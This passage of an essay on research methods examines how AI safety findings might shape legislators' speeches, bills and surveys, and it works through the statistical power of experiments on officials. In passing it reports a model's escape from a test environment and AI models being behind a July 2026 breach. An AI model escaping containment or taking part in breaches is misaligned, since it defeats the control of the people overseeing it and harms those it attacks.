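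Mentions of a named finding are less prone to this problem. On 16 April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced its Mythos model, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, many members openly worried about company disclosures such as Anthropic's statement that it was limiting access to Mythos because of the model's apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

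The account of the meeting shows that Anthropic's disclosure reached legislators within weeks, which a count of speeches about AI risk couldn't have shown. But organizers usually invite company executives and academics in advance, so the announcement probably changed what members said and not whether they met. Members also raised deepfake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran. The account describes worry about the model's hacking ability but doesn't mention the model's escape from a test environment, so a researcher would have to code the two results separately, even though Anthropic published both at about the same time.

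Members also cite findings to support what they already wanted. In September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) that Congress should act, citing the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, a later Anthropic report on misuse of its models, and Coxon's resignation. But she also wrote that she had unveiled a draft AI bill earlier in the year. The disclosures may have made her more determined or given her better arguments, but they can't have been the reason for the draft.

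A researcher can allow for this by checking each member's earlier record. A citation of the breach is better evidence if it comes from a senator who had never mentioned AI risk than from one who has campaigned on it for years. A change in what a member proposes is also stronger evidence. First-time speakers are fairly easy to count, and many members have yet to speak about AI. In Schiff's data, only 291 of the 612 members who used Twitter ever posted about it.

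### Citations and the state committee reports

A citation in an official document takes more work than a remark in a speech, since somebody had to find the source and decide to include it. Committee reports are a good place to look for citations, as are the "findings" sections that open some bills. A bill's announcement is weaker evidence than its text. WLRN reports that the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the Hugging Face incident when they announced the bill on 9 September, but that doesn't show whether the incident affected any of its provisions.

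The most systematic comparison of official documents with AI safety research concerns the American states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched for AI committees set up by state governors and legislatures. They found 31, of which 18 had published a report. They recorded every risk that each report mentioned and matched it to a category in the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents. Then they compared how often each category appeared:

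| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

(The study's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but no whole number of reports out of 18 makes 13%. Three would be 16.7%.)

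The committees discussed bias about as often as researchers did, but none of their 18 reports mentioned the risk closest to what happened in July 2026. If each report had a 48% chance of mentioning that risk, the chance that all 18 would omit it is less than one in 100,000. The smaller differences are less certain because the study's cutoff for calling a risk over- or under-represented was lenient. A gap just large enough to meet the cutoff arises by chance about one time in five, so several of the 24 categories could have met it by chance.

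The comparison also favours the research documents, which the repository's compilers chose because they classify risks. A 5-page state report can't cover as much as a 100-page one. One researcher did most of the matching. Industry may also have influenced the choice of subjects, since 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee came from companies.

The study doesn't estimate the effect of any finding, but it provides a useful baseline from reports published in 2025 or earlier. If a third of the reports published in 2027 discuss AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, that will be a clear increase from zero. This measure has plenty of room to rise, unlike polls on AI regulation, where support is already high. The cause of an increase would still be uncertain, because the reports might cite an incident, a warning or each other, so the researcher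 would have to check which sources they name.

### When a bill borrows text

Text-reuse software looks for wording that two documents share. It splits each document into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words and counts the sequences found in both. A 40-word sentence contains 36 such sequences. If a drafter copies the sentence and changes one word in the middle, 31 of the 36 still match, an overlap of 86%. If the drafter changes every fifth word, the overlap is zero. The method therefore finds copied wording but misses ideas that a drafter has borrowed and rephrased.

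Legal phrases such as "not later than 180 days after the date of enactment" appear in thousands of bills, so researchers ignore sequences that are common in older legislation. They can also run a placebo test by comparing the finding's wording with bills introduced before the finding came out. If the overlap is as high as it is for later bills, the wording was already in use.

Most findings are numbers, which rarely become legal provisions. Definitions and recommendations are easier to copy. A finding can therefore influence policy without any of its text being reused, but text reuse is strong evidence of influence when it appears.

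Lobbyists' drafts can also make the results misleading. One example is the draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that policymakers had asked what its policy framework would look like as a bill. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models in mid-September.

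Text reuse between a safety report and a bill does not show that the report's finding persuaded Congress. Suppose the final bill shares whole sentences with Anthropic's draft, and the draft shares sentences with one of the company's safety reports. The wording could have reached the bill through lobbying even if no senator had read the report. The negotiators and Anthropic may also have developed the idea together, in which case neither copied the other.

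The overlap may also come from an older source. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the breach. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down. That is very little time to write a bipartisan bill, and a California bill that the governor vetoed two years earlier contained a similar requirement. Comparing the two texts would help show how much of the new bill existed before July.

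### Who said it first?

Researchers can also look for influence by studying the order in which people use an idea. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In a thematic analysis of 15 hours of testimony, Leach grouped statements by theme and looked for recurring ideas. Industry witnesses and senators both expressed three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

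Leach argues that the senators adopted these ideas from industry but dropped the qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Close reading can detect this change, which a keyword count would miss.

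The order of the quotations doesn't always support the argument, however. To show that senators shared the industry's belief in inevitability, Leach quotes an executive from the chip company Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker, who used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, and both were probably repeating a cliché. Even where a witness spoke first, the senators may already have held the same view. Comparing their earlier speeches with those of senators outside the subcommittee would help show whether the testimony changed anything.

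### Lead-lag models

Lead-lag models test the order of events statistically. The most common is vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. With weekly speeches S and news articles N, and a lag of one week, the equations are

Sₜ = a₁ + b₁Sₜ₋₁ + c₁Nₜ₋₁ + error

Nₜ = a₂ + b₂Sₜ₋₁ + c₂Nₜ₋₁ + error.

The Granger test checks whether c₁ is zero. If it isn't, last week's news helps predict this week's speeches after allowing for last week's speeches, and researchers say that news "Granger-causes" speeches. If b₂ isn't zero either, news and speeches each help predict the other.

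The name is misleading, because one series can predict another without affecting it. Suppose each incident leads to 10 articles that week and 2 speeches the next, when members have had time to prepare, and that members would have given the same number of speeches without the articles. Then Sₜ = 0.2 × Nₜ₋₁ exactly, so the test will show that articles predict speeches perfectly, even though they have no effect on them.

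A Granger test can reverse cause and effect when events are planned in advance. If a committee announces a hearing for the end of the month, journalists may write about the subject beforehand, and the test will make it look as if their articles caused the hearing.

Schiff's study is the main example of these methods applied to AI. It compared the 1,477 congressional messages with 4.9 million public messages tagged #AI and 5,773 New York Times articles, week by week. When public messages were one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted 1.5 more messages about AI that week, 22% above their baseline. The association from Congress to the public was much smaller, at about 2%. Schiff concluded that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI, but only for AI in general and for innovation, with no significant effect for ethics.

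The evidence that the public came first is weaker than it looks. The 22% figure is for the same week, and when Schiff used only public messages from one to three weeks earlier, the effects became smaller and statistically insignificant. The vector autoregression showed an effect over the following weeks, but it used a technique that attributes any movement two series share within a week to whichever series the researcher lists first, so the result depends partly on that choice. Schiff warns against reading the results as causal, because the models leave out elections and events that could have drawn the attention of Congress and the public at the same time.

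The null result for ethics is also uncertain. A one-standard-deviation rise in public messages about ethics was associated with 13% more such messages from Congress (p = 0.149). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −5% to +31%, which includes the 20% that Schiff found for innovation. The study therefore can't show that the public has less influence on what Congress says about ethics than on what it says about innovation.

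The share of Congress's AI messages that concerned ethics grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the same share of the public's messages rose only from 5–6% to 8%. The change in the public's messages therefore can't explain most of the growth in Congress's. Published findings about biased algorithms are one possible explanation. Schiff's data alone aren't enough to test this, but a researcher could add the publication dates of such findings to the same series.

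### Recesses, hearings and elections

The congressional calendar alone can produce a false effect. Congress is usually in recess in August, the month after the July 2026 disclosures. The House then sat only in the week of 14 September before breaking until after the election. A finding published in early October could not have caused a reaction on the House floor during that break, however alarming it was.

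Counting speeches per sitting day helps separate changes in interest from changes in the legislative calendar. In an invented example, if members give 40 speeches on AI risk over 20 sitting days in June and 15 over 5 days in September, the total falls but the rate rises from 2 a day to 3. The last days before an election recess are unusual, though, because leaders schedule urgent bills and members speak with the election in mind. The researcher can compare speeches on AI with speeches on a similar subject in the same week, since a shortage of floor time should affect both.

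The date of a hearing doesn't reliably show what caused it. The "Rogue AI" hearing took place the day after President Trump and six companies signed their accord on AI safety, and Senator Blumenthal used it to criticize the accord. Comparing the days before and after the signing would show an increase in speeches about AI risk. But Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had written to OpenAI weeks earlier about an investigation, so the hearing would probably have happened without the accord. It's better to use the date when a committee first planned or announced a hearing, if it is available.

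### Too few laws to count

Enacted laws are the most important outcome but the rarest. In September Reuters said the Senate's AI bill was unlikely to become law even if Congress approved it, because Trump had suggested that he wouldn't sign it. If Congress passes no AI safety law in the year before a finding or the year after, counting laws can't show whether the finding made one more likely.

Small counts have the same problem. Suppose a legislature passes an average of 2 AI safety laws a year, and a finding doubles that to 4. Without the finding, 4 or more laws would still pass in about 14% of years, so even a doubling wouldn't be statistically significant.

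There are more laws to study at the state level. Migineishvili and colleagues cite figures showing that one state AI law had been enacted in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. But most of these laws have little to do with the risks that safety findings describe, and comparisons between states are subject to spillover because a national news story reaches all of them.

Researchers can count steps that come before a law is enacted, such as bills introduced, cosponsors added or committee votes. Cosponsor records are especially useful because they include names and dates, so a researcher can see who joined a bill in the weeks after a finding and whether they had supported similar bills before. These steps are weaker evidence of policy change than an enacted law, since most bills never become law.

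## How do policymakers respond to repeated surveys and to evidence sent at random?

Speeches and bills show the positions that officials take in public. An official may worry about a finding without mentioning it, or cite a finding without being worried by it. Researchers can survey officials in confidence, though a before-and-after survey of officials has the same weaknesses as one of the public. Some researchers have therefore run field experiments, in which they send information to randomly chosen offices and record what those offices do next.

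### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a before-and-after survey of American policymakers on AI. The researchers worked with CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys local and state officials and draws random samples from a list it updates every year. Elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships answered identical questions in two waves, 524 in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves.

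The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a margin of error of about ±6 points on the change. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%.

Republicans seem to have moved much more than Democrats, but the evidence is mixed. Support rose 16 points more among Republicans, a gap that chance would rarely produce with samples of this size. Yet the difference between the parties wasn't statistically significant in Hatz and colleagues' regression, which used the whole five-point scale and so also counted Democrats who went from agreeing to agreeing strongly. Democrats also had less room to move. If nobody turned against regulation, 44% of the Republicans who didn't support it in 2022 later did, compared with 36% of such Democrats.

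Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected AI to do, or in their support for specific policies such as a tax on robots. But the survey could have missed real changes in support for specific policies. To keep the survey short, each official saw only five of the fifteen questions on these policies, so about 170 people in each wave answered each question. With groups that small, a simple comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 15 points or more. The change on the general question about regulation was easier to detect partly because everyone answered that question.

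The two waves had different respondents, so nobody can tell whether individual officials changed their minds. The second sample was also more Republican (59%, compared with 55% in the first), which should have lowered support for regulation slightly. CivicPulse had the gender of 508 of the 524 people in the first wave but only 358 of the 504 in the second, so the adjustment for gender relies partly on values that a statistical model filled in.

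Other events in the thirteen months between the two waves could also have changed opinion. ChatGPT, a product rather than a finding, was released, and in the spring of 2023 public warnings about extinction appeared and federal and state governments began to take up AI regulation. The heads of the leading laboratories signed their statement on extinction risk on 30 May, in the middle of the second wave's interviews, so a researcher could use the unexpected-event design to compare people interviewed before and after it. Even if the date split the 504 respondents evenly, the statement would have had to move opinion by about 11 points to be detected reliably.

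Local officials are an imperfect stand-in for the people who write AI safety law. Of those surveyed, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% didn't feel informed enough to make them.

### State legislators and federal staff

Surveys of more powerful officials are harder to interpret. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Republicans were slightly over-represented, but the sample otherwise resembled state legislators as a whole. With 129 answers, a result near 50% has a margin of error of almost ±9 points.

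When only 2% of legislators respond, the news can also greatly change the mix of those who answer. If an alarming finding changed nobody's mind but raised the response rate among worried legislators from 2% to 3%, the measured share who are worried would rise from 40% to 50%. That false increase is more than twice the one in the earlier example of a public opinion poll.

The survey also followed up an experiment in which two of the researchers, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, had emailed the same legislators' offices about AI that year. Anyone who used the survey as a baseline would therefore be measuring legislators whom researchers had recently tried to interest in AI.

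Commercial surveys reach more federal officials. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported a 2026 survey in which Penta Group, a consultancy, questioned 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Of these, 27% said AI tools inform their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. If the earlier wave was as large, the margin of error on that rise is about ±2.5 points. But Axios doesn't say how many people Penta invited or whether any of them answered in both years, and the published questions cover officials' use of AI, not their views on regulating it.

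The survey shows that findings may now reach officials through chatbots. An aide who asks one about AI safety gets a summary that the researcher can't see and that may differ from one user to the next.

CNCT Capitol Pulse surveys congressional aides. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported that 57% of them wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI. It gives no sample size, and the word "reasonable" probably raised support for that option. Capitol Hill has about 12,000 aides, so a sample large enough to measure small changes is conceivable.

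The surveys differ so much in whom they asked that joining them into one series would be even less reliable than joining polls of the public:

| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Number | Same people twice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | Local elected officials | Spring 2022, spring 2023 | 524, then 504 | No |
| Jacobson and colleagues | State legislative offices | From December 2021 | 129 | One wave only |
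| Penta Group | Federal policymakers and senior staff | 2025, 2026 | 2,060 in 2026 | Not reported |
| Capitol Pulse | Congressional aides | Reported February 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

An older survey could extend the local series backwards. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) reports an October 2020 CivicPulse survey of 690 local officials, though it asked mostly about uses of AI such as self-driving cars. CivicPulse could also repeat questions more often, as it surveyed local officials three times in 13 months for *Polarization in America* (2025). Adding two or three questions on AI safety to a series like that would cost little and would provide a baseline for every later finding.

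### How small a change could a panel detect?

Interviewing the same officials repeatedly would improve precision, for the reasons given earlier for the Annenberg panel. Suppose 150 officials answer a yes-or-no question twice, opinion is evenly split, and the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.6. The standard error of the change is

√[2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) / 150] = 0.037,

or 3.7 points. The smallest change the panel could detect with 80% power is 2.8 times that, or about 10 points. Two separate samples of 150 could detect only about 16 points. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, the panel could detect a shift of about a quarter of a point.

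Precision improves a little if the researcher only wants to know about the current Congress. It has 535 voting members, so a sample of 150 would cover 28% of them, and sampling error shrinks as a sample approaches the whole group. The smallest detectable change falls to just under 9 points. This holds only if the 150 are a random sample, which they won't be if members choose whether to take part.

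A shift of 9 or 10 points is still large. A finding that moved 5% of Congress, or about 27 votes, would be politically important, but the panel would probably not detect the shift.

### Who answers, and how honestly

The correlation of 0.6 depends on the same person answering each time, but busy members often leave surveys to their staff. Jacobson and colleagues describe their respondents both as state legislators and as legislative offices. If a different aide answers the second time in half of the offices, and two aides' answers correlate at only 0.2, the average correlation falls to 0.4 and the smallest detectable change rises from 10 points to 12.5. Researchers should therefore recruit named individuals and ask them to answer for themselves. A panel of aides is also a reasonable choice, since aides read the reports and draft the bills, but the results would then describe aides rather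 than members.

Officials may also give guarded answers. A senator who is privately alarmed by a finding may not want to put that in writing while her party's leaders oppose regulation. CivicPulse guaranteed confidentiality to Horowitz and Kahn's respondents, which makes candid answers more likely if respondents trust the guarantee.

A list experiment lets pollsters measure agreement with a sensitive statement without anyone having to reveal their own view. One random half of the sample sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same four plus the sensitive one, and the difference between the average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. With 75 people in each half, and counts that typically vary by about one statement, the estimate has a margin of error of around ±32 points, which is too large for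 the method to be useful with a panel of this size.

Repeated interviews can change the people being interviewed. An aide who gets a questionnaire about AI containment every three months may start reading about it, and after a year the panel could know more about it than the rest of Congress. To check for this, the researcher can recruit 300 people, then interview a random half in the first wave and everyone in the second. Any difference between the two halves in the second wave is due to the first interview or to chance. With 150 people in each half, the check will detect only a large difference, so it's also worth hiding the subject by asking about AI alongside taxes, housing and health.

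### Elections and turnover

Survey panels lose members over time, and panels of politicians lose many at once. If a fifth of the remaining members drop out before each new wave, a panel of 150 has 77 left after three more waves, and the smallest change it could detect rises from 10 points to 14. Those who stay are probably the most interested in AI.

The November 2026 elections make this worse for any panel that began before them. Democrats won both chambers, so committees will have new chairs when Congress convenes in January 2027, and many committee aides will lose their jobs or move. A researcher who interviewed offices before the July disclosures has until January to reinterview the departing members and staff.

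Turnover also creates a choice of estimand. Suppose 15% of members leave, and support for mandatory testing is 20 points higher among their replacements than it was among them. Support among the members who stay rises by 2 points. (These numbers are invented.) The change for Congress as a whole is

0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7 points.

A panel of continuing members would show a shift of 2 points, which is the right number for judging whether a finding persuaded legislators. It is too small for judging how far Congress has moved, because that requires adding a fresh sample of newcomers to the panel.

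Even a perfect panel survey would record the background trend along with any effect of a finding. Random assignment is the most reliable way to separate the two.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

The largest published experiment on how legislators respond to information about AI is by Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Chance decided which of six versions each office got. The versions combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing AI:

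- **Narrative.** A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the US and China.
- **Expert information.** Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- **Control.** Background on the think tank, with a link to its website.

One frame emphasized technological competition and the other ethics. Every email also invited the office to a December webinar for state legislators. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

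Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than with the control email, and 34% higher with a narrative. These are relative increases, so the absolute difference depends on how many control offices engaged. If 10% did, the rates would be 12.8% with expert information and 13.4% with a narrative. If only 2% did, they would be about 2.6% and 2.7%, and the narrative email would have engaged fewer than one additional office in a hundred.

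Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives were as effective as expert information. With a control rate of 10% and about 2,400 offices per group, the gap between the two would have a margin of error of about ±1.9 points. Narratives could have been anywhere from a tenth less engaging than expert information to a fifth more engaging, so the experiment shows only that neither had a big advantage. The ethical and economic frames also did about equally well, in both parties.

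Schiff and Schiff report that offices engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and money, and in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI. If offices in those states engaged more because they knew less about AI, an AI safety finding sent today might get less attention than the 2021 emails did, since legislators have now heard of AI.

Clicks can also mislead, because many organizations use security software that opens every link in an incoming email. If 2% of the people in one group and 3% in another really click, and software opens the links in another 5% of emails in each group, the measured rates are about 7% and 8%. A relative increase of 50% then looks like one of 14%. Attending a webinar is better evidence, because software doesn't do it.

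An experiment with constituent mail gives a rough idea of how often legislators reply to emails. Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, describes a Cornell study that sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators. They replied to 17.3% of the messages written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Legislators have reasons to answer voters that don't apply to think tanks, so a researcher sending out safety findings should expect fewer replies.

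### Bringing researchers to Congress

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, tested a much stronger treatment than an email on the 116th Congress (2019–2021). They randomly assigned some congressional offices to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme on child and family policy. Programme staff asked each office about its existing priorities, such as the opioid crisis, then matched the office with researchers who worked on those subjects and arranged meetings and follow-up.

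Offices in the programme introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence, according to Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), which one of the programme's designers wrote. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* reports that these offices also came to place 7% more value on using evidence to understand problems. That rating came from staff who had just received free help and may have wanted to be polite. The increase in bills is more convincing because offices are unlikely to introduce a bill just to please a researcher.

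But the outcome was whether a bill's text contained terms about research and evidence, so a bill that calls for "evidence-based programs" would count even if its sponsor had ignored everything the researchers told her. The programme also wasn't meant to produce more legislation, as Inverse's *For the people* notes, or to push it in any direction. The trial therefore shows that sustained contact can change how Congress writes bills, but not that learning a particular fact changes what a member wants.

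The number of offices limits any trial like this. Suppose control offices introduce an average of 4 relevant bills each, and the counts vary only by chance. Detecting a 23% increase then takes about 83 offices in each group. Real counts vary more, because a few members introduce dozens of bills and many introduce almost none. If the variance is double, the trial needs about 165 offices in each group, or 330 in total, which is more than 60% of Congress. Most AI safety groups couldn't give personal attention to 165 offices.

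### Four bills out of sixteen

For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, Zelizer (2018) gave randomly chosen legislators research about proposals pending in their state legislature. In a Niskanen Center interview, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state, where he met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and drew four at random for each legislator, which let him learn more from fewer legislators.

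In this design, each legislator is in the treatment group for four bills and the control group for the other twelve. With 75 legislators, that makes 300 briefed legislator-bill pairs and 900 unbriefed ones. If 20% of legislators would support a typical bill without a briefing, and their decisions on different bills are independent, the design could detect an effect as small as about 7.5 percentage points. Briefing half of the 75 on a single bill could detect only effects of about 26 points or more. The repeated design also controls for differences between legislators, since one who supports every bill does so in both groups.

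Zelizer's conclusions were optimistic. The interviewers summarize them as policymakers following informed expertise, which includes following well-informed colleagues.

Safety findings would suit the same design. A researcher could prepare briefings on 16 findings, each relevant to a different pending bill or amendment, and give every legislator four. This would also show whether findings in general have an effect, which an experiment with one finding can't. Finding 16 separate bills would be difficult, because findings about hacking, deception and failed safeguards might all be relevant to the same proposal for mandatory testing. A legislator who had read about one of them could then no longer serve as a control for the others.

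### When offices talk to each other

Legislators talk to each other, so information from one legislator's briefing may reach others. The Niskanen Center quotes Zelizer's general finding that legislators take cues from the best-informed among them and follow when those colleagues change position. Such spillover makes the control group a poor estimate of what would have happened without any briefings.

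Suppose 20% of a legislature would support a bill if nobody had a briefing. A researcher briefs a random half. Support rises to 30% among those briefed and to 24% among the rest, who heard about it from colleagues. The measured difference is 6 points, but the briefings raised support by 10 points among those briefed and by 7 points in the legislature overall. Spillover of this kind makes a finding look less influential than it was, and the error is largest for the findings legislators discuss most.

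A two-stage design can measure spillover. The researcher first picks some states at random where no office gets the finding, then sends it to half of the offices in the remaining states. Comparing the other half with offices in the untouched states shows how much the finding spread.

Assigning whole states reduces statistical precision because legislators in the same state resemble one another. There are about 147 state legislators per state. If 5% of the variation in the outcome lies between states, the design effect is 1 + 146 × 0.05, or 8.3. A comparison between states that includes all 7,355 legislators is then only about as precise as one with 890 independent legislators.

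Evidence sent to lawmakers in some states may also affect lawmakers in states that weren't sent it. *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation* reports a field experiment on whether support for a policy spreads between legislators in different states who had signed the same environmental statements. Lawmakers working on AI have similar networks. The nonprofit CivAI, which demonstrates the dangers of AI to officials, has presented to a working group of lawmakers from several states who study AI regulation, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. A researcher should identify such groups beforehand and either assign all of a group's members to the same condition or leave them out.

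### From opening an email to casting a vote

Most field experiments measure attention because it's easy to count. Before a click on a link can lead to a policy change, the office still has to read the material, believe it, decide that it calls for a new rule, and have a bill to support.

If a tenth of the offices that receive a finding read it, and a tenth of those cosponsor a testing bill they would otherwise have ignored, cosponsorship rises by 1 percentage point. If 5% of legislators would have cosponsored anyway, detecting that increase takes about 8,100 offices in each group, but the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators. An experiment on all 535 members of Congress, with a bill that 10% would cosponsor anyway, could detect an effect of about 7 points or more.

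Votes are even harder to use as an outcome. Party leaders decide which bills get a vote, and most bills never do. Those that do often pass or fail by margins that no single piece of information would change. An experiment run before party leaders have scheduled a vote could end without one to measure.

Attention also doesn't show which side an office is on, since a legislator who opposes regulation might click on a safety finding to prepare a rebuttal. Information can also push officials away from the position it supports. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) tested messages in favour of public investment in childcare and found, unexpectedly, that stories could reduce state legislators' support. Researchers should therefore use two-sided tests and read what offices say afterwards to see whether a finding caused alarm or complacency.

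Stories may still be the best way to get an email opened. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials, of 5,946 to 11,212 emails each, that tested adding a personal story to fact sheets on substance use. The recipients were legislators whom the researchers had identified as champions of the issue. Emailing champions makes sense for advocates, who need their allies to be active, but researchers can learn little from it about the undecided legislators whose votes a finding would have to change.

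### Is it ethical to experiment on officials?

Many ethics boards treat politicians differently from other people. The University of Pennsylvania exempted Horowitz and Kahn's survey from full review partly because everyone in it was a public official. Hatz and colleagues obtained approval from Syracuse University, and CivicPulse asked their respondents for consent. Researchers running a field experiment usually can't ask for consent beforehand, because an office that knows it is in a study of AI safety emails will treat those emails differently.

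These studies mainly take up officials' time, which their constituents pay for. In the Cornell experiment, legislators' offices answered about 5,200 messages. If each reply took five minutes, staff spent more than 430 hours on misleading mail. Staff who learn that some letters come from researchers may also take real letters less seriously. An experiment on safety findings can avoid both problems by using the sender's real name, reporting a true finding, and requiring no reply.

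Others may object that researchers shouldn't influence legislation at all, since a successful experiment may change a law that affects people who never took part. Crowley's team dealt with this by offering evidence and not opinions, which Penn State distinguishes from lobbying. The distinction is less clear for AI safety, because choosing which findings to send is a way of taking sides. A laboratory that sent only alarming results, or only reassuring ones, would be lobbying even if it chose the recipients at random. Drawing the findings at random from everything published that year, or having people with opposing views choose them, would partly solve this problem.

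Withholding information from the control group is easier to justify because the finding is already public, nobody has shown that emailing it does any good, and the control offices can have it once the study ends. Zelizer's approach is easier still to defend, because a caucus can brief only a limited number of people and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. CivAI could do the same if more legislators asked for demonstrations than it had time to give.

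### Sending a safety finding to half the offices

An experiment with a real finding could use the Schiffs' design but measure the response in public records instead of clicks. The best findings to use are ones few officials have heard of, such as Claude Mythos Preview's escape from its test environment.

1. **Choose the offices.** State legislatures are the better setting, because there are enough of them. All 50 meet in 2027, most from January, when members are deciding which bills to support.
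2. **Group them.** The researcher sorts offices by state, party, chamber and whether the member has ever sponsored an AI bill, and then tosses a coin within each group. The two halves will then be alike in the characteristics that affected engagement in the Schiffs' study.
3. **Write two emails.** One gives the finding in a page, with its source, its main caveat and a link, and no recommendation. The control email has the same sender, length and layout, but summarizes published research on an unrelated subject such as bridge maintenance.
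4. **Register one main outcome.** It might be whether, within 60 days, the member speaks or posts about AI safety, or sponsors or cosponsors a bill on it. People who don't know which email the office received should code each action as for or against restrictions.
5. **Send the finding to everyone else** when the 60 days are over.

With about 3,680 offices in each half, and 5% of control offices taking some action anyway, the experiment could detect an increase of about 1.4 percentage points. If a tenth of the offices read the email, 14 of every 100 readers would have to act because of it to produce that increase, which would be a strong reaction to a page of text. A researcher who can afford it should also phone the offices, because doubling the share who read the finding halves the share of readers who would have to act.

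Leaving 20 states untouched to measure spillover would reduce the main comparison to about 2,200 offices in each half and raise the smallest detectable effect to about 1.8 points. Under the same assumption about how similar legislators within a state are, the spillover test could detect only effects larger than 4 points on offices that never got the email.

A follow-up survey wouldn't add much. If 2% of offices answered, as they did for Jacobson and colleagues, there would be about 74 answers in each half, and the finding would have to move opinion by 23 points for the survey to detect it. Offices interested in the finding might also be more likely to answer, which would undo the benefit of random assignment.

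This design would estimate how reading a finding affects legislative offices, without the pressure from reporters, voters and rival members that a widely publicized finding brings. If findings usually change policy through that pressure, the experiment could correctly show that reading a finding has no effect, even though the same finding would have led to a law if it had made the front pages.

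## What can be inferred from one event or a handful?

A finding that makes the front pages reaches voters and legislators across the country within a day or two. The researcher then has no comparison group that couldn't have heard of it, and she can no longer randomize who hears of it. Even if she interviews thousands of people or counts thousands of speeches afterwards, she has observed only one famous finding.

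### Why more respondents don't help

Suppose other news pushes support for AI regulation up or down each month by a random amount with a standard deviation of ω. A pollster interviews n people before a finding and n after it. On a question that splits opinion evenly, the variance of the change is

2 × 0.25/n + 2ω².

The first term, sampling error, shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. If ω is 2 points, polls of 1,250 people give a standard error of 3.5 points, and polls of 100,000 people give 2.8. Even the larger polls could reliably detect only effects of about 8 points or more. The power calculations for polls in earlier sections counted only sampling error, so real polls would have less power than those calculations showed.

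Standard statistical methods can understate uncertainty when only a few units are treated. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports simulations that compared a handful of treated units with 100 untreated ones, where the treatment had no effect. A common test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. The test estimates the random variation among treated units from the differences between them, so with only one treated unit it estimates that variation as zero.

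Adding untreated units doesn't fix this, because the problem depends on the number of treated units, not their share of the total. The remedies estimate the treated unit's random variation from other data. Some use untreated units and assume that the treated unit's variation resembles theirs. Others use earlier periods and assume that the variation hasn't changed over time.

### Placebo dates

The simplest way to borrow from earlier periods is to repeat the analysis on dates when nothing of the kind happened:

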